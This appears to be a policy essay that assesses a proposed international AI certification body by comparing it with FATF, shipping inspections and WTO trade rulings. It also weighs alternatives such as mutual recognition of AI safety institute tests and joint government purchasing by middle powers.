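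FATF, which the G7 founded in 1989, puts countries with weak controls on a public grey list and the worst on a black list. Banks impose most of the penalty, because they don't want to risk handling suspect money. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This gives governments a strong reason to change their laws. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

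It is much harder to tell whether criminals now launder less money, as Trager and colleagues admit in a footnote. FATF itself found that many countries were not using their new laws effectively. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn in *AI Certification* that certification schemes commonly fail in this way, because the certificate does not reflect what people do in practice. FATF has also been more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest mark for finding out who really owns American companies, but the country has never been on either list.

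Shipping is the closest parallel to the problem of companies shopping for lenient rules. An owner can register a ship in Liberia without ever sending it there, much as an American company can register in Delaware. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships, and they now rank flags by how often inspectors detain ships that fly them. A poor ranking brings more inspections, and a detained ship loses money every day. These penalties started a race to the top, in which owners want a flag with a good record and registries compete to offer one. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest open registries, are now on the inspectors' white list.

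Port inspections have little effect on ships that don't need to use the ports that carry them out. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil to Asia, many under obscure or false flags and with doubtful insurance. An uncertified AI industry could survive in the same way if it had enough customers outside the IAIO's membership.

Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties with a trade component are more likely to work. The study only partly supports this. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties about trade and finance usually achieved their aims and that most others did not, which doesn't show that trade bans make a safety treaty work. But they did identify enforcement as the design choice with the most potential to improve other treaties.

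### Could it start without the United States?

The United States rejects centralised international control of AI, and most leading developers are American. Chatham House (2026) argues that coordination is now "close to impossible", partly because the US and Chinese governments put national advantage first. It advises governments to work out in advance what they would try to agree after an AI-driven crisis.

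The plan answers some of the American objections. Foreign inspectors would not enter American laboratories, and the founders would not need a treaty. The board could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest beginning with "just a few major players" and letting the trade bans draw in the rest.

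However, the United States would still have to let an outside body judge its rules, and it has no federal frontier AI law to judge. If it stayed out, members would have to do without American models or exempt them. With an exemption, the system would apply to almost everyone except the country with the most frontier developers. The plan therefore looks unrealistic until Congress passes a law strong enough to certify, or an accident changes US policymakers' minds.

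### Downloads and hidden training runs

A country can stop an uncertified plane or ship when it lands or docks, but anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than goods and that export controls would have to develop further. They want regulators to control access to the most capable models and prevent unauthorised copying. These measures would not help if the developer's country did not take part.

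Governments could still apply a ban to users, by forbidding banks, hospitals and cloud companies to run models from uncertified countries. Developers in those countries would lose their law-abiding customers, and with them much of the commercial benefit of lax rules. Criminals would ignore the ban, so it would do far more to keep business from moving to those countries than to prevent harm from their models.

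The part of the plan that covers goods made with AI looks unworkable. If a programmer in an uncertified country uses a local model to write part of an accounting program, the finished code may show no trace of it. The timber trade has a similar problem, which the Forest Stewardship Council handles by certifying the firms that trade the wood at each stage. Tracking every firm that uses a chatbot would cost far more than it was worth. Governments could more easily enforce a ban limited to models and the services that run on them.

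Regulators would also need to know who is training frontier models. Under the licensing scheme, data centres would account for the chips they buy and report customers who train such models. A developer might split a training run among several data centres to stay under the threshold, and regulators could catch this only by comparing reports, possibly across borders. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, so a fixed threshold misses more of these models over time. To update it, the IAIO might need to know the methods that laboratories most want to keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest restricting such information to a few trusted staff, as the atomic energy agency does with intelligence from governments, though they don't expect this to solve the problem fully.

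The plan does not cover military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the AI laws it examined, and that governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead. A country could therefore earn its certificate while doing its riskiest AI work in a military laboratory.

### Trade law and poor countries

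World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow governments to restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism as safety. A government may also have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think well-designed bans based on agreed international standards would probably comply, though they note some doubt about whether trade law covers AI.

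They may be too confident, because certifying countries is legally riskier than certifying products. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. Because the United States certified countries, it turned away shrimp even from boats with the right nets. The judges upheld a revised ban in 2001, after the United States had agreed to accept foreign programmes that worked about as well as its own and had tried to negotiate with the exporters. The IAIO's members could copy this flexibility and let a careful developer in an uncertified country apply for approval of its own model.

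A ban could be legal and still be unfair to poor countries, which have little to bargain with and may lack a competent regulator. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies for any government that asks, and help other governments build their own agencies. ICAO has done something similar. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

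This help would not remove the main drawback for a country like Kenya, which has no frontier developers to regulate. If China stayed outside the IAIO, Kenya would have to choose between certification and cheap Chinese models, and as a member of WAICO it might well choose the models. A fairer version of the proposal would automatically certify countries without frontier developers or large data centres and let them keep using open models below a set level of capability.

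The IAIO's host would gain less power than Sunak's phrase about a "home" of AI safety regulation suggests. ICAO has its headquarters in Montreal and the IMO in London, but officials in Washington and port inspectors in Rotterdam decide which foreign airlines and ships get in. As host, Britain could draw on experts at AISI to supply auditors and help draft standards. But it has no binding rules for frontier developers, so it would probably fail its first audit.

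### Accepting each other's tests

Governments could instead agree to trust one another's test results. Under mutual recognition, AISI might test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and Canada would accept the report without repeating the test. Makers of electrical goods already benefit from such a system. Trager and colleagues describe how its testing bodies review one another's work and how its rules forbid countries to repeat tests, so that none can use retesting to keep out foreign products.

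AI testing is not yet reliable enough for a rule that strict, but the network of institutes has done some of the groundwork:

- Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*.
- Another exercise covered AI agents, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its cybersecurity tests (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)).
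- By February 2026 the members had agreed on principles such as reproducibility, but were still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

The crucial question is what to share, because no government can judge a foreign report that gives only a pass or a fail. A government needs to know how the testers ran the model and scored its answers. The guidance that the AI Security Institute announced in July 2026 covers both, among other subjects.

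Recognition would prevent much duplicated work. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have founded institutes since the network began, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Suppose ten institutes would each spend £1 million testing the same model. If one tested it and a second checked the result, they would spend £2 million instead of £10 million, and eight fewer outside teams would need access to the unreleased model.

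Recognition would do much less to prevent weak rules. If a country does not require developers to test their models, a foreign test result satisfies no legal duty there. Developers might also shop around for the most lenient institute, as with the EU's sandboxes, and one institute's mistake could spread to other countries, as one regulator's did with the 737 MAX. The institutes could reduce both risks by repeating a random sample of one another's tests and suspending recognition of any institute whose results were often wrong.

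A host could keep the reference tests and organise these checks. Britain is the obvious candidate because it already coordinates the network, but it should let another member check AISI's results.

Britain has been building up to this through separate agreements. It has agreed to share expertise, staff and computing power with Canada (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*), and to do joint research and develop good testing practice with Australia (ITPro, *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*). On 12 November 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Norway to explore joint testing (Teige, 2026, *Norway and Britain’s AI Pact*). Such cooperation is easier than recognition because each government can still ignore the other's findings.

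### Buying and testing together

Middle powers, countries with some global influence but much less than the United States or China, could also pool their testing and purchases. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security, Reuters reported. She said AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had interested other governments. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) drew on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. That October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observed that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, and urged Britain to help.

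RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a more specific proposal, that Britain and Canada buy AI jointly for public services and the armed forces, align their standards and certification, and test systems together. Allies in Europe and Asia could join later. The paper's main aim is to get AI into wider use, and it treats safety as a condition for public trust.

Joint buying could also serve safety more directly. Suppose a developer would have to spend 5 to meet a government's conditions, such as outside testing and prompt incident reports, but would earn only 2 from its contracts, and so would turn them down. If six such governments set the same conditions, the contracts would earn the developer 12 and it would accept. The governments must agree on identical conditions, because meeting six different sets could cost the developer as much as 30.

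Setting conditions on government purchases avoids several of the IAIO's problems. It doesn't require a treaty, and trade law gives governments more freedom over what they buy than over what they allow into their markets. They can also deal with American companies directly, regardless of the US government's view of new institutions. Governments could use the Manchester Compact's guardrails on incident reports and independent checks as the conditions.

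Its reach would be limited, however. Developers that don't want public contracts could ignore the conditions, and those that do could still sell untested models to other customers. Members would also be tempted to favour their own companies, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let each country develop and use AI in its own interest. If governments take this to mean buying from national suppliers, they will have little left to buy together. The Carnegie Endowment similarly warns that middle-power cooperation in general depends on common aims, money and domestic politics.

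Washington also offers middle powers an alternative, the Pax Silica scheme for AI supply chains. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June 2026 after France dropped its opposition. Brookings concludes that countries will align with American schemes by default until middle powers build their own. A buying coalition would have to avoid looking like an anti-American bloc, since its members still need American chips and models.

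The host of such a coalition would provide a secretariat, run the shared tests, draft the common contract terms and perhaps negotiate with suppliers. Britain suits this role better than that of certifier, because it has AISI and a large public health service that buys technology, and it would not need to pass a frontier AI law first. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, suggests that middle powers could also act as neutral parties that verify agreements between others. Britain would find that harder, since China may not regard a close American ally as neutral. Switzerland or another country outside the American alliances might do it better.

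A buying coalition could in time grow into something like the IAIO. Its members would already have a common set of tests and some experience of which conditions developers can meet. One by one, they could then extend those conditions from the models governments buy to the models companies are allowed to sell.
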